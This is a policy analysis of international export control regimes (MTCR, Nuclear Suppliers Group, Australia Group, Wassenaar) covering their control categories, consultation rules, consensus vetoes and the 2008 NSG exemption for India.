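### The missile regime's two categories

The MTCR divides its list into two categories. Category I consists of complete rockets and drones that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, their most important subsystems (such as rocket stages and guidance sets), and the facilities for producing them. The MTCR guidelines set a "strong presumption to deny" any Category I sale, whatever its purpose, and ban the sale of production facilities outright.

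Category II covers less sensitive goods, including propellants, special steels, navigation instruments and test equipment. It also includes complete rockets and drones that can fly 300 kilometres but cannot carry 500 kilograms. Governments judge these sales case by case. The presumption of denial still applies if the exporting government believes the item is meant for delivering weapons of mass destruction.

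The regime's founders took 500 kilograms as roughly the weight of a simple nuclear warhead. A rocket flies further with a lighter load, so a manufacturer could appear to stay below the threshold by advertising a missile that carries 800 kilograms for 250 kilometres. The MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024) therefore requires governments to account for the trade-off between range and payload.

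A simple model shows how much this can matter. When a rocket runs out of fuel, its speed v is roughly

v = u × ln(m₀ ÷ m₁) − L

Here u is the speed of the exhaust, m₀ is the rocket's mass at launch, m₁ is its mass once the fuel is gone, and L is the speed lost to gravity and air resistance. The rocket then travels about v² ÷ g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared.

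Suppose the advertised missile has 1,200 kilograms of structure, 3,000 kilograms of fuel and an exhaust speed of 2,300 metres per second, and loses 540 metres per second of speed during the burn. With an 800-kilogram payload, it weighs 5,000 kilograms at launch and 2,000 when the fuel is gone. Its final speed is about 1,567 metres per second, which gives a range of 250 kilometres. With a 500-kilogram payload, the final speed rises to about 1,799 metres per second and the range to 330 kilometres, which puts the missile in Category I.

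The opposite can happen with a smaller rocket. The results below are for a rocket with 700 kilograms of structure and 1,800 kilograms of fuel, with the other figures unchanged.

| Rocket | As advertised | Range with 500 kg | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger | 800 kg for 250 km | 330 km | I |
| Smaller | 300 kg for 340 km | 250 km | II |

These figures are only illustrative, and the model leaves out the distance covered while the engine burns. A licensing office would use a proper simulation, but it would also calculate how far the rocket can carry 500 kilograms.

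Sellers can't lower the official range by restricting how the buyer operates the system. When calculating range, governments assume full tanks and ignore operating limits, including the reach of a drone's radio link. For drones, they count the one-way distance at the most fuel-efficient speed and altitude. A reconnaissance drone that never flies more than 200 kilometres from base, because its operators always bring it home, may have an official range of 1,000 kilometres.

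The threshold also applies whatever the rocket is for. The guidelines state that they are not intended to impede national space programmes, but a satellite launcher that meets the threshold is still in Category I, because much the same rocket could carry a warhead.

### Consulting after a refusal, and controlling what isn't listed

All three groups have a no-undercut rule, which is meant to stop a buyer from getting a refused order filled by another member. They also have catch-all controls, which can apply to items that aren't on the list.

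| Group | Before selling what another member refused | When an unlisted item needs a licence |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Consult the member that refused the dual-use item | The item is or may be intended for a nuclear explosive activity |
| Australia Group | Consult the member that refused an "essentially identical" export | The government has told the exporter that the item may be intended for chemical or biological weapons |
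| MTCR | Consult the partner that refused the listed item | The government has told the exporter that the item may be intended for delivering weapons of mass destruction |

The Australia Group has the most precise no-undercut rule. An export is "essentially identical" to one already refused if it involves the same chemical or biological agent, or equipment with the same or similar specifications, and goes to the same consignee (the party that receives the shipment). The duty to consult ends if the earlier refusal has expired or the refusing government has withdrawn it.

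The other two groups' public guidelines contain no such clause. The nuclear group's rule appears in its official history, published by the IAEA, among the decisions taken in Warsaw in 1992. The missile regime's rule appears in the MTCR's answers to common questions, which describe partners as "bound" by it, though only politically. BIS, the US Commerce Department's export control bureau, tells American companies that all three groups require consultation before a member approves the same or similar items for the same end-user.

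None of these rules obliges the second government to refuse. The first government gets a chance to explain what it knows, which may be valuable if its intelligence is better, but unlike a CoCom member it has no veto. The rules mainly prevent a member from taking over a rejected order without the government that rejected it finding out.

The Australia Group's definition also makes the duty to consult easy to avoid. Suppose France refuses to sell a precursor to a chemical company, and a sister firm then orders it from Italy. The consignee has changed, so Italy has no duty to consult France, even if the chemical ends up in the same factory. The American description, which refers to the end-user, would cover this case if Italian officials realised who the end-user was.

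A buyer can also ask for a model that falls just below the limits on the list, and only a catch-all control can stop that sale. The MTCR's members made catch-all controls compulsory in 2003, and the nuclear group followed in 2004. In the missile and chemical groups, an exporter needs a licence if its government has told it that the goods may be meant for a weapons programme. If the exporter itself knows that they are, it must tell the government, which then decides whether to require a licence.

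Neither of the two parts covers an exporter that only suspects a weapons use. Some governments close this gap in their own law. The Official Journal of the European Union (2026) records that a Czech exporter needs a licence as soon as it has "grounds for suspecting" such a use. In a country that applies only the common minimum, a company with the same suspicion could ship the same goods without a licence, unless its government had warned it.

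The nuclear group's clause is different because it doesn't mention what the exporter knows, and each government implements it in its own way. It is narrower than the group's controls on listed goods because it covers only nuclear explosive activities. For example, the guidelines cover a listed pump for an uninspected enrichment plant even if nobody can show a link to a bomb, but the common catch-all clause doesn't clearly cover an unlisted pump for the same plant.

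The Australia Group's no-undercut rule does not apply to refusals made under a catch-all control, and BIS describes the same exclusion for the MTCR. If Germany uses its catch-all power to stop the sale of an unlisted valve, another member may therefore sell an identical valve without consulting Germany. The nuclear and chemical guidelines only encourage members to share information about such refusals, though BIS says many countries do take them into account in practice. The gap is still serious, because a buyer who has just failed to get a listed item has a strong reason to try an unlisted one.

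### How neutral the rules are

The Nuclear Suppliers Group says it is committed to "the neutrality of export controls", and none of the three sets of guidelines names a country to be denied goods. The only named exception favours EU members, which the nuclear group and the Australia Group allow to apply the rules to trade with one another in light of their EU commitments.

But the rules still depend on who is buying, most clearly on the buyer's treaty status. The full-scope safeguards condition applies only to non-nuclear-weapon states, which the NPT defines as those that had not tested a nuclear device before 1967. China had, but India and Pakistan first tested later, and accepting inspections can't change their status. The condition applies equally to all non-nuclear-weapon states, including the group's own members. Most members have no complete fuel cycle and import much of what they need,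 so they have to give the same assurances as outsiders.

End use is a more neutral test in principle, because anyone can have a peaceful purpose. But officials can't observe a future use, so they have to infer it from what they know about the buyer, which soon leads them to consider the buyer's country. Under the missile guidelines, they consider the "capabilities and objectives" of the recipient's missile and space programmes, and the Australia Group has a matching factor for chemical and biological activities. Under the nuclear group's dual-use guidelines, they consider whether a government's "actions, statements, and policies" support non-proliferation. According to Brockmann, Australia Group members also discuss specific countries at a regular meeting called the Information Exchange.

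A supplier can refuse a nuclear sale even if the buyer's country meets every formal condition. Since 1994 the nuclear guidelines have included a Non-Proliferation Principle, under which a supplier should approve a trigger-list sale only if it is satisfied that the sale won't contribute to the spread of nuclear weapons. This applies even if the buyer's country belongs to the NPT and has full-scope safeguards.

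This discretion is useful because a supplier that looked only at treaty status would have had no grounds to refuse Iraq while Iraq was secretly working on a bomb. But a clause that lets a supplier act on suspicion also lets it refuse a country it dislikes for other reasons. The guidelines therefore allow different answers to two countries that have signed the same treaties, accept the same inspections and place the same order.

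Governments also use their discretion to favour friends. The Australia Group lets each member speed up licences for destinations it judges to have "consistently excellent" non-proliferation credentials, but has no common test for this. The MTCR's guidelines do not distinguish between partners and outsiders, yet in 2006 the U.S. Department of Commerce required licences for listed dual-use missile technology to every destination except Canada. In January 2025 President Biden told American agencies to be more flexible in reviewing certain Category I military exports, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's guide, *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)*. He could do this by national memorandum, without asking the other partners to amend anything. The United States had also acted alone in 2020, when it decided to treat some slower drones less strictly.

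Such cases prove that neutral wording allows selective licensing, but they don't show how common it is. Most of the nuclear group's refusals concern states with uninspected programmes, but that is no evidence of bias, since the rules single out such programmes. A proper test would compare how members treated similar buyers from different countries, but outsiders can't carry it out because the denial notifications are confidential.

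Rules that leave officials less to judge are harder to apply selectively. The MTCR's ban on selling Category I production facilities has no list of factors for officials to weigh and no exception for trusted buyers, so on paper it applies equally to sales to Britain and Iran.

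## Membership, consensus and the states left outside

All the supplier groups decide by consensus, meaning a proposal passes unless a member opposes it. The missile regime's partners could ban the sale of missile factories only because none of them objected. According to Brockmann, the Australia Group has occasionally changed its lists between meetings by setting a deadline for objections and treating silence as agreement.

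### What one objection can stop

Consensus gives each member a veto over more than changes to the control lists. A single member can keep an applicant out, block a public statement by disputing its wording, or stop the annual plenary meeting by opposing every candidate to chair it.

The MTCR publishes the points that partners "tend to consider" when a country applies, such as whether it has effective export controls. Meeting them doesn't entitle the country to join. Italy vetoed India's application in October 2015, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)*, and India joined the following June after a deal with Italy. Press reports linked the veto to an unrelated quarrel over two Italian marines accused of killing two Indian fishermen.

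Larger groups give more governments the chance to object. Suppose each member independently has a 1% chance of opposing any proposal. A group of n members then reaches consensus with probability 0.99ⁿ, which is about 93% for the seven governments that founded the nuclear group and 62% for its present 48. If one of the 48 instead opposes half of all proposals, the probability drops to about 31%. These numbers are only illustrative, because governments sound each other out and drop proposals that would fail. Brockmann (2019), in *Challenges to Multilateral Export Controls*, reported that critics blamed the groups' enlargement for making consensus harder. On these assumptions, though, one frequent opponent reduces the chance of consensus by a larger proportion than adding 41 ordinary members does.

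There is still a good case for the consensus rule. The groups can't force a government to refuse a licence, so a majority that listed an item over Russia's objection would not stop Russia from selling it. When the objector is a major supplier, effective control depends mostly on its consent. The veto is much harder to defend when the objector makes very little of the item, because the other members could control the item effectively without that country's help.

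### Russia's vetoes and what still passed

Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the MTCR and the Wassenaar Arrangement have had to find consensus between Russia and governments arming Ukraine.

The MTCR has had the most trouble. It held a plenary in Rio de Janeiro in October 2023, but held none and published no statements in 2024 or 2025. The EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service, attributes the lack of a 2025 meeting to a "blockage over the chairmanship" but doesn't name the country responsible. The Nuclear Threat Initiative records one revision of the MTCR's control list in 2024, which changed only a technical note about iron alloys.

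Nine EU countries are also waiting to join the MTCR: Croatia, Cyprus, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Malta, Romania, Slovakia and Slovenia. The EEAS calls the blockage of their membership "longstanding". The partners had already failed to agree on new members at their 2011 plenary, so the war in Ukraine can't be the only reason.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group kept meeting, but its members disagreed too much to issue a public statement after the 2024 plenary in Rio de Janeiro or the 2025 plenary in Cape Town. In Cape Town they also deadlocked over who should chair the group in 2026. They settled on Argentina, which had held the post only a few years earlier, to serve until the end of 2026.

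The nuclear group nevertheless amended its lists after both plenaries, as it had in 2023. The 2025 change to the turboexpander entry lowered the outlet temperatures it covers and added helium. In 2024 the members also finished a five-year review of enrichment technology and commercial practices. They concluded that the related part of the guidelines needed no changes, as Tropepi told the NPT's review conference. They may have been satisfied with the text, or they may have seen little chance of agreeing on a new one.

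Russia vetoed several additions to the Wassenaar Arrangement's control list, according to SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a chapter of its 2026 yearbook. But in 2024 the members did adopt new controls on sub-orbital spacecraft and high-performance additive manufacturing, a kind of industrial 3D printing, according to EEAS. The next year they mostly revised existing entries, for example by raising the energy density at which rechargeable batteries come under control. They also dropped certain temperature sensors and underwater vision systems that they judged to have no military significance, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025).

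Russia therefore blocks controls selectively. Mariani says in *Export Controls Beyond Security*, a consultancy briefing from May 2026, that Russia has often vetoed controls on technologies relevant to its own military capabilities. If that is right, Russia is using its membership to protect its ability to buy those technologies. The inequality for supplier restraint doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that members are deciding whether to give up sales. A member that wants to buy the goods has a reason to oppose the control even if it has nothing to sell.

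Russia presents itself as a member in good standing. In *Statement by Mr. Mikhail Kondratenkov*, it told the NPT's 2026 review conference that the nuclear group had shown export controls could work "on a non-discriminatory basis", and that Russia put the group's decisions into its own rules without delay. This doesn't contradict the reports of vetoes, since a government can promptly apply every agreed decision and still block others.

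The United States has become less active. SIPRI describes it as the leading member of all four groups "until recently". In March 2025 the US Department of Commerce reportedly restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings and sharply cut its officials' contact with foreign governments. An absent government does not block decisions under a consensus rule, but the groups have relied on the United States for much of their work, including running the nuclear group's information system and writing the Australia Group's handbook for its control lists. They have also relied on it to press reluctant suppliers, and no other member is able to take over that role.

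### Whether the Australia Group did better without Russia

The Australia Group held plenaries in 2024, 2025 and June 2026. It issues a statement after each one and can name the countries that concern its members.

| Group | Russia a member? | Plenaries in 2024 and 2025 | Public statements | Control list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Yes | Both held | None after either plenary | Amended after both plenaries |
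| MTCR | Yes | Neither held | None | Technical note changed in April 2024 |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | Yes | Both held | Issued by the chair in 2025 | Some additions adopted, others vetoed |
| Australia Group | No | Both held | Issued by the chair | Most consistent at agreeing changes |

Russia's absence explains some of this, but the Australia Group is also organised differently. Australia chairs it permanently, so members never have to agree on a chair. The chair, not the group, issues the plenary statement. Brockmann says members have in practice always agreed on the text, but that issuing it in the chair's name has ensured there is always a statement and left more room to mention particular countries. Wassenaar's experience suggests that this matters. Its members include Russia and Ukraine, yet its chair still published a two-page account of the 2025 plenary, while the Nuclear Suppliers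 Group published nothing after its own.

Australia permanently chairs the Australia Group and pays for its secretariat, and Australian agencies also chair the technical subgroups. In the other regimes, subgroup chairs volunteer or rotate. Brockmann warns that under this arrangement the other members could become complacent and leave the agenda to Australia.

The Australia Group has gone ten years without a major reform, and Russia's vetoes can't explain why. Only Mexico, in 2013, and India, in 2018, have joined since 2007. The group publishes no guidance on specific implementation problems, such as how to treat technology stored in the cloud, while the nuclear group and Wassenaar publish a good deal that non-members find useful. It has reported no regional meetings with non-members since 2022, though it has invited selected countries to sessions at its smaller meetings.

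Brockmann gives several possible reasons why all the groups are slow to control new technologies. They meet at most twice a year and lack high-level political support. Governments may also hesitate to list a technology that is still changing, because the limits they set could soon be wrong and could cost their own companies business. These obstacles would remain in a group of allies only. The evidence since 2022 suggests that leaving Russia out made routine decisions easier but did not make the group more ambitious.

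### Adopting blocked items without the group

When one member of a group vetoes a control, the others can still adopt it nationally. For example, when Russia blocks a proposed Wassenaar entry, the governments that support it can add it to their national lists. SIPRI reports that members have done this for quantum computers, semiconductors and additive manufacturing, after first discussing them in Wassenaar.

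The EU has made this a regular procedure. In January 2024 the European Commission proposed uniform EU controls on items that the groups had failed to adopt because of blockages or delays. Several member states had already introduced their own controls. In June 2025 the member states agreed to apply these national controls across the EU, and the Commission added them to the common list that September. According to the University of Liège (2025), the updated list combines the groups' 2024 decisions with items that the groups could not agree on unanimously but that EU members endorsed.

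Many countries copy the EU's control list, so a country that belongs to none of the supplier groups can still end up controlling an item that Russia vetoed in the Wassenaar Arrangement. Wassenaar also remains useful to members whose proposals are blocked, because their experts can work out there what a sensible control on quantum computers would cover, and their governments can then adopt similar limits at home.

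National controls are weaker than a group decision in two ways. Governments may adopt different versions, or none, so exporters face different rules and buyers can look for the most lenient supplier. The groups' arrangements for sharing refusals and consulting before a sale also mainly cover items on the agreed lists, so other members may not learn of a refusal under a purely national entry. SIPRI warns more generally that controls made outside the groups disrupt the shared evaluation of technology that the groups took decades to develop.

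These weaknesses matter little if nearly all the producers are in countries that adopt the control. But if the country that vetoed it is a large producer, other countries' national controls leave its companies free to take the orders.

Mariani describes a more radical proposal, a "Wassenaar minus one", in which the arrangement would expel members that obstruct it, and notes reports that Russia has used the arrangement's information-sharing channels to gather intelligence. Because decisions require consensus, a member could presumably block its own expulsion, so the others would probably have to leave and start a new group. They would lose little in technologies where Russia sells almost nothing, but doing the same in nuclear trade would release one of the world's main reactor exporters from rules it says it follows. SIPRI observes that proposals for alternative groups have gained little support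 so far.

### China's applications

China is the most important supplier outside most of the groups. It joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004 and applied in the same decade to join the MTCR, the Australia Group and Wassenaar. SIPRI says the applications stalled because members remained worried about China's proliferation record, and that China then lost interest.

China's missile exports help explain why members worried about its application to join the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR). In 1988 China sold Saudi Arabia several dozen missiles with a range of about 3,000 kilometres, ten times the MTCR's threshold. China later agreed to apply the MTCR's guidelines, but a 2010 Congressional Research Service report still raised doubts about its commitment, citing claims that it had sold sensitive missile technology to Pakistan, Iran and North Korea. The Nuclear Threat Initiative lists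 the application as still under review.

Joining a supplier group can lead a country to change its export law. According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2010), China revised its export regulations after joining the group to require full-scope safeguards and add a catch-all control. However, other members soon objected to China's reactor sales to Pakistan, so the new regulations did not ensure that China would export as they expected.

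SIPRI suggests that the three groups review China's applications, although it acknowledges that this would be very hard at present. Since 2023, China has greatly expanded its export controls, particularly on critical minerals, and has used them to retaliate against other countries. Admitting China might bring those controls closer to the groups' common lists. A white paper that China published in late 2025 speaks well of the groups and stresses China's active role in the nuclear one, which suggests it has not rejected them altogether.

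The objection to admitting China is that it would get a veto. The members' experience with Russia makes that a serious drawback, and it would be permanent, while the benefit would depend on how China behaved as a member. But the groups' rules leave a large gap if one of the biggest manufacturers of chemicals, drones and electronics applies them only when it chooses. The case for admission is stronger for products that China leads in making, because a list it helped write and applied would be worth much more than a tougher list it ignored. For products it mostly buys, the harm from its veto could outweigh the benefit of its restraint.

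India's case is less contentious, and it has joined all the groups except the nuclear one, where its bid has not won consensus.

### Adherents and copyists

A country can declare itself an adherent without the members' approval, but few have done so. The MTCR has four adherents. In June 2025, Brockmann counted six for the Nuclear Suppliers Group and only Kazakhstan for the Australia Group, before Albania and Montenegro joined it. Chile announced in 2022 that it intended to become an Australia Group adherent but had not sent the formal notice by June 2025.

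Some countries adhere to the MTCR while they wait to join it. Three of its four adherents (Cyprus, Estonia and Latvia) are among the nine EU countries whose membership is blocked. They apply the controls but have no vote on them. Blocking their membership therefore does little to weaken their controls, but it keeps willing governments out of the meetings where partners share intelligence and discuss refusals. The MTCR has no observer status that might let them attend.

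Brockmann gives several reasons why other countries hold back:

- they see adherence as second-class membership, or as a sign that they have settled for less;
- it brings them no automatic right to join later;
- the Australia Group's offer to adherents is vague, though in practice it includes briefings and help with the control lists;
- some governments think the treaties on chemical and biological weapons already require enough of them.

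States outside the groups can get most of the benefit of adherence without declaring it. Countries that adopt recognised controls may become more trusted buyers of advanced technology, because sellers worry less that they will pass the goods on. Singapore and the Philippines, for example, have adopted the Australia Group's control lists and run advanced licensing systems, but neither had become an adherent by mid-2025. Most countries that have set up export controls since 2004 use the group's lists in some form.

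A country that copies a supplier group's control list may still grant nearly every export licence, or miss later changes to the list. The Australia Group says it engages with around 50 non-members a year, partly to brief them on such changes.

### The dispute at the United Nations

In December 2021 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese-sponsored resolution called "Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security". It adopted others with the same title in 2022 and 2024. According to Brockmann, many governments took the resolutions to be accusing the supplier groups of denying other countries their right to technology for peaceful purposes.

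The votes split mostly along membership lines. None of the Australia Group's 42 member countries voted for any of the three resolutions. India abstained each time, while Argentina abstained on the first two, in 2021 and 2022, and voted against the third. Chile, the would-be adherent, abstained on all three. Kazakhstan, the group's only adherent at the time, voted for all of them.

Support for the resolutions is an unreliable measure of opposition to the groups. Brockmann thinks the resolutions appealed to wider grievances, including over unilateral sanctions, particular licensing decisions and individual countries' own controls. A government that resented American sanctions could vote for them without having any view on the nuclear group's trigger list. China's position is also mixed, since it belongs to the nuclear group and praises it.

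The complaint is much older than these resolutions. While governments were negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention, non-aligned states argued that its Article XI, on economic and technical development, would prohibit barriers to trade in chemicals. The Australia Group's members replied that their controls served the treaty's purpose. A similar argument continues over Article X of the biological weapons treaty, though it became less intense after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when more governments accepted that export controls could help keep such weapons from terrorists.

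Critics describe the groups as cartels. A commercial cartel is a set of sellers who secretly agree to limit supply, usually to raise prices. The supplier groups resemble one in that they choose their own members, meet in private and make rules that affect buyers who had no part in the discussion. The Australia Group's entry criteria strengthen the comparison by requiring applicants to make, export or tranship controlled goods. Limiting membership to countries with something to control makes practical sense, but it excludes countries that only buy the goods, however good their record.

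The groups' defenders mostly answer by pointing to the effects on trade. The European External Action Service (EEAS) calls the 2024 resolution a "misinformation-based attempt to undermine export controls" and says no evidence shows that the controls hold back peaceful use or sustainable development. It argues that governments refuse particular sales because of risks assessed case by case. The European Union has also told the UN that public lists and clear guidelines help trade by giving exporters the confidence to sell sensitive goods to trusted buyers. The very low refusal rates in Europe support this, but they don't count buyers who never applied because they expected a refusal, or companies that stayed out of a market to avoid the paperwork.

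A commercial cartel gains from the scarcity it creates, whereas a government that refuses a licence normally loses its company the order. This is a strong reason to doubt that the supplier groups exist to make money for their members, but it is less convincing when members use export controls outside the groups for commercial or strategic advantage. SIPRI warns that controls aimed at particular countries can also damage the legitimacy of neutral ones, and it criticises both the United States and China for using controls as bargaining tools. A buyer who has just lost access to a machine may care little whether the refusal was based on a group's list or a purely national one.

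The complaint about procedure is harder to answer, because it would stand even if the controls never blocked a legitimate sale. The Australia Group has responded by publishing its control lists and the factors it considers when adding to them, and by explaining some of its decisions. Brockmann recommends that it publish more guidance and try to recruit members and adherents from regions where it has few, but he would keep the entry criteria. Discussions of individual refusals also have to stay confidential if governments are to share intelligence. Kazakhstan's votes suggest that such measures have limits, since it had regular contact with the group's chair and briefings on list changes but still sided with the critics all three times.

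## The 2008 exemption for India

In September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group lifted its full-scope safeguards condition for India, whose 1974 nuclear test had led to the group's creation. The United States, which had pressed the group to adopt the condition in 1992, asked for the exception. All 45 member governments had to agree, and almost half of them had wanted changes only weeks earlier.

### From the 2005 statement to the first Vienna meeting

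In a joint statement in July 2005, President George W. Bush promised to work to remove the limits on nuclear trade with India. The Indian prime minister, Manmohan Singh, promised to separate India's civilian nuclear facilities from its military ones and to open the civilian ones to IAEA inspectors. The American motive was largely strategic. According to Hibbs (2024), in *Will India and Pakistan Ever Join the Nuclear Suppliers Group?*, Washington saw India's growing power as a counterweight to China, and Bush's future cabinet members were preparing to resume nuclear cooperation before he took office.

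Singh announced the details in March 2006. India would put 14 of its 22 thermal power reactors, the ordinary kind, under inspection. Six of the 14 were already inspected under older supply contracts, so the offer added eight. The remaining eight thermal reactors would stay outside inspection, as would two fast breeder reactors, which produce more material suitable for bombs than they consume. That December the US Congress passed the Hyde Act, which allowed nuclear trade with India on certain conditions, including that the trade would stop if India tested another nuclear device, unless the president intervened.

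The inspection agreement nearly failed in India. Communist parties that had kept Singh's coalition in power opposed closer ties with the United States, and on 22 July 2008 his government survived a confidence vote by 275 to 256. The IAEA's board approved the agreement on 1 August. Indian officials suggested that inspections would last only as long as foreign fuel supplies did, and pointed to India's right to take "corrective actions" if supplies stopped. That phrase appears only in the agreement's preamble. An IAEA source quoted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S.-Indian Nuclear Deal Reaches NSG Brink* said a preamble creates no rights or obligations, and that India could not end the inspections on its own.

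Five days after the board's decision, the United States sent the Nuclear Suppliers Group a draft exemption with no conditions, as India had asked. The members discussed it in Vienna on 21 and 22 August. Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland raised the main objections. Almost half the members proposed about 50 amendments, according to WILPF (2008), a women's peace organisation that opposed the exemption. The objectors wanted nuclear trade to end if India conducted another nuclear test. They also wanted a ban on selling India enrichment and reprocessing technology, wider access for inspectors under an Additional Protocol, and regular reviews of India's conduct.

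Congress had already required American nuclear trade with India to end if India tested a nuclear device, which made it awkward for the administration to argue against the same condition in Vienna. Howard Berman, who chaired the House Committee on Foreign Affairs, warned that an unconditional exemption would put American companies at a disadvantage, since their French and Russian competitors would not have to meet the same conditions. On 2 September he released answers that the administration had asked his committee to keep private, which showed that American promises to help India obtain fuel were not meant to protect it from the consequences of a test. Varadarajan (2008), who covered the talks for an Indian newspaper, reports in *Thirty words that saved the day* that when the group met again two days later, New Zealand and Ireland were among those asking why it should accept weaker conditions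 than the United States required for itself.

### How the objectors came round

Germany, which chaired the group, had been urging India for at least a month to issue a statement of its non-proliferation policies. India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, issued one on 5 September. It included the sentence "We remain committed to a voluntary, unilateral moratorium on nuclear testing", as quoted in Disarmament Diplomacy. India had held this position since 1998, but the statement gave doubtful governments a reason to accept the exemption. Austria later called it decisive in persuading it to withdraw its objections, Rediff reported.

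The six governments still wanted the exemption to depend on India's promises. India refused, and so did Russia and France, which did not want a committee to force them to end their trade. The compromise described the exemption as "based on" India's commitments, "as reiterated by India on September 5, 2008". Argentina and Brazil, which wanted to protect their own access to enrichment technology, then added "without prejudice to national positions thereon". The six governments could tell their parliaments that the exemption was based on India's promises, while Indian officials believed the added words weakened the link between the two.

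India accepted a final draft shortly before 11:30 on Friday night. At two in the morning Austria, China, Ireland and New Zealand were still undecided, but all four had agreed by the time the full meeting resumed at eleven. The US secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, telephoned foreign governments throughout. Varadarajan's *NSG waiver enables member states to provide India full civil nuclear cooperation* quotes a European diplomat as saying that his country and several others had been "leaned on at the highest levels". They had also received assurances that no member intended to sell India enrichment or reprocessing equipment, and that members would consider India's compliance before approving any sale.

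An Indian official told Varadarajan that none of the last four "wanted to be the last man standing". A simple model shows how much this can help a sponsor. Let b be what blocking the proposal is worth to each objector, P the total pressure that the sponsor can apply, and k the number of objectors who share it. An objector holds out while

b > P ÷ k

Suppose b is 10 and P is 48. Six objectors would each bear 8 and five would each bear 9.6, so in both cases they would hold out. Four would each bear 12, which is more than b, so they would all give way. The sponsor therefore has to win over only two of the six by other means, such as a reassuring statement. The numbers are illustrative, and real pressure does not fall equally, but the model explains how a determined sponsor can overcome a veto that every member formally has.

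Sources disagree about China's role. Lewis (2008) wrote that China apparently tried to block the exemption behind the scenes, and that Bush had to intervene directly with President Hu Jintao. Varadarajan's Indian source said China raised no specific objection and only needed time to get approval from Beijing. In either case, China would have been the most prominent country to veto the exemption, and it did not do so.

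The Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted the exemption by consensus on 6 September, according to its *NSG Public Statement* (2008). One diplomat told Reuters that the decision met with "complete silence".

### What the text allowed and what it left out

The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Text of the India-related waiver by the Nuclear Suppliers' Group (NSG)* (2008) runs to five numbered paragraphs. Paragraph 1 sets out the members' aims and notes India's energy needs. Paragraph 2 lists steps that India had "voluntarily taken":

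- deciding to separate its civilian facilities and declare them to the IAEA;
- negotiating the inspection agreement that the IAEA's board approved in August;
- committing to an Additional Protocol for its civilian facilities;
- refraining from passing enrichment and reprocessing technology to countries without it;
- setting up an effective national export control system;
- matching its control lists to the group's and committing to follow the group's guidelines;
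- continuing its test moratorium and its readiness to work towards a treaty banning the production of material for bombs.

Paragraph 3(a) waives the full-scope safeguards condition so that members may sell India reactors, fuel and other trigger-list items for peaceful use in facilities under IAEA inspection. All other guidelines still apply. Paragraph 3(b) allows sales of dual-use goods for the same facilities. Paragraph 3(c) requires members to tell one another at each plenary about the trigger-list sales they have approved. It does not require them to report dual-use sales, and it only invites them to share information about their own agreements with India.

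In paragraph 3(d), the group asks its chair to consult India. Under 3(e), members must meet if any of them believes circumstances require it, and then act under paragraph 16 of the guidelines. Under that paragraph, a nuclear explosion is a reason to consult, and members may agree to end their trade. Paragraph 4 provides for consultations with India about changes to the guidelines, so India can comment on changes to the rules it promised to follow but cannot vote on them. Paragraph 5 deals only with sending the text to the IAEA.

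| What the objectors wanted | What the text provides |
|---|---|
| An end to trade if India tests | A meeting if any member asks for one, with any joint cut-off needing consensus |
| No sales of enrichment or reprocessing technology | The existing guideline that members should "exercise restraint" |
| An Additional Protocol | India's commitment to sign and follow one |
| Regular reviews of India's conduct | Reports on trigger-list sales and consultation among members |

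The missing test cut-off matters because the group decides by consensus. Any one government could have blocked the exemption before it was adopted on 6 September 2008, and any one can now block its repeal, even after an Indian test. Each supplier can still end its own sales. New Zealand declared on the day of adoption that a test would make the exemption "null and void", and Japan and Ireland made similar statements, according to the Arms Control Association's *NSG, Congress Approve Nuclear Trade with India*. But Mukherjee had told India's Parliament that the country had a sovereign right to test and would do so if its national interest required it. Lewis remarked that one side had to be wrong about the consequences, adding, "I am not eager to find out which." India has not tested since 1998, so the disagreement is unresolved.

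The members eventually closed the gap on enrichment and reprocessing. They were already negotiating stricter conditions for such sales in 2008, and governments expected that buyers would soon have to belong to the NPT. This helped the United States persuade them not to insist on a ban for India alone. Rice also promised Berman that this requirement would be the administration's "highest priority" at the group's November meeting. Agreement took longer, partly because Canada objected to "black box" sales, in which only the supplier has access to the technology, as the Arms Control Association's *Unfinished Business for the NSG* explains.

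The group finally adopted the stricter conditions in 2011. Indian media and opposition parties called them a reversal of the exemption, according to World Politics Review's *NSG's India Waiver Highlights Flawed U.S. Approach*. But the exemption had left sales of this technology subject to the group's ordinary guidelines, which the members could tighten without India's consent.

### What each supplier stood to gain, and what it sold

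Russia had the most immediate interest in the exemption because it had already negotiated a deal to supply India with four more reactors if the group lifted its restrictions. France had a preliminary agreement and also hoped to sell reactors. The United States wanted a strategic partner and orders for its companies. Canada, Australia and Kazakhstan had uranium to sell, and India mines little of its own. China had much less to gain because India was a rival.

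The strongest objectors, Austria, Ireland, New Zealand and Norway, have no nuclear power stations and had almost nothing to sell, so keeping the restriction would have cost their companies very little. This may have made it easier for them to defend the rule, but they also could not offer India a rival deal or put commercial pressure on the countries that wanted to sell.

The House approved the American trade agreement with India by 298 to 117, and the Senate approved it by 86 to 13 on 1 October 2008. India planned 12 nuclear plants with American and French companies, but Hibbs reported in late 2024 that none had materialised. Officials from the supplier countries mainly blamed India's liability rules. A 2010 law had allowed a plant's operator to claim against its equipment supplier after an accident.

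India repealed that law in December 2025, according to India Gazette's *India needs green bonds, blended finance and export credit support*. In August 2026 it was still consulting on draft rules for approving foreign reactor designs, according to The Express Tribune's *India opens nuclear sector to proven foreign technology* (2026). Construction had already begun on four more Russian-designed reactors at Kudankulam in southern India between 2017 and 2021. The United States, which did most to obtain the exemption, therefore gained much less reactor business from it than Russia.

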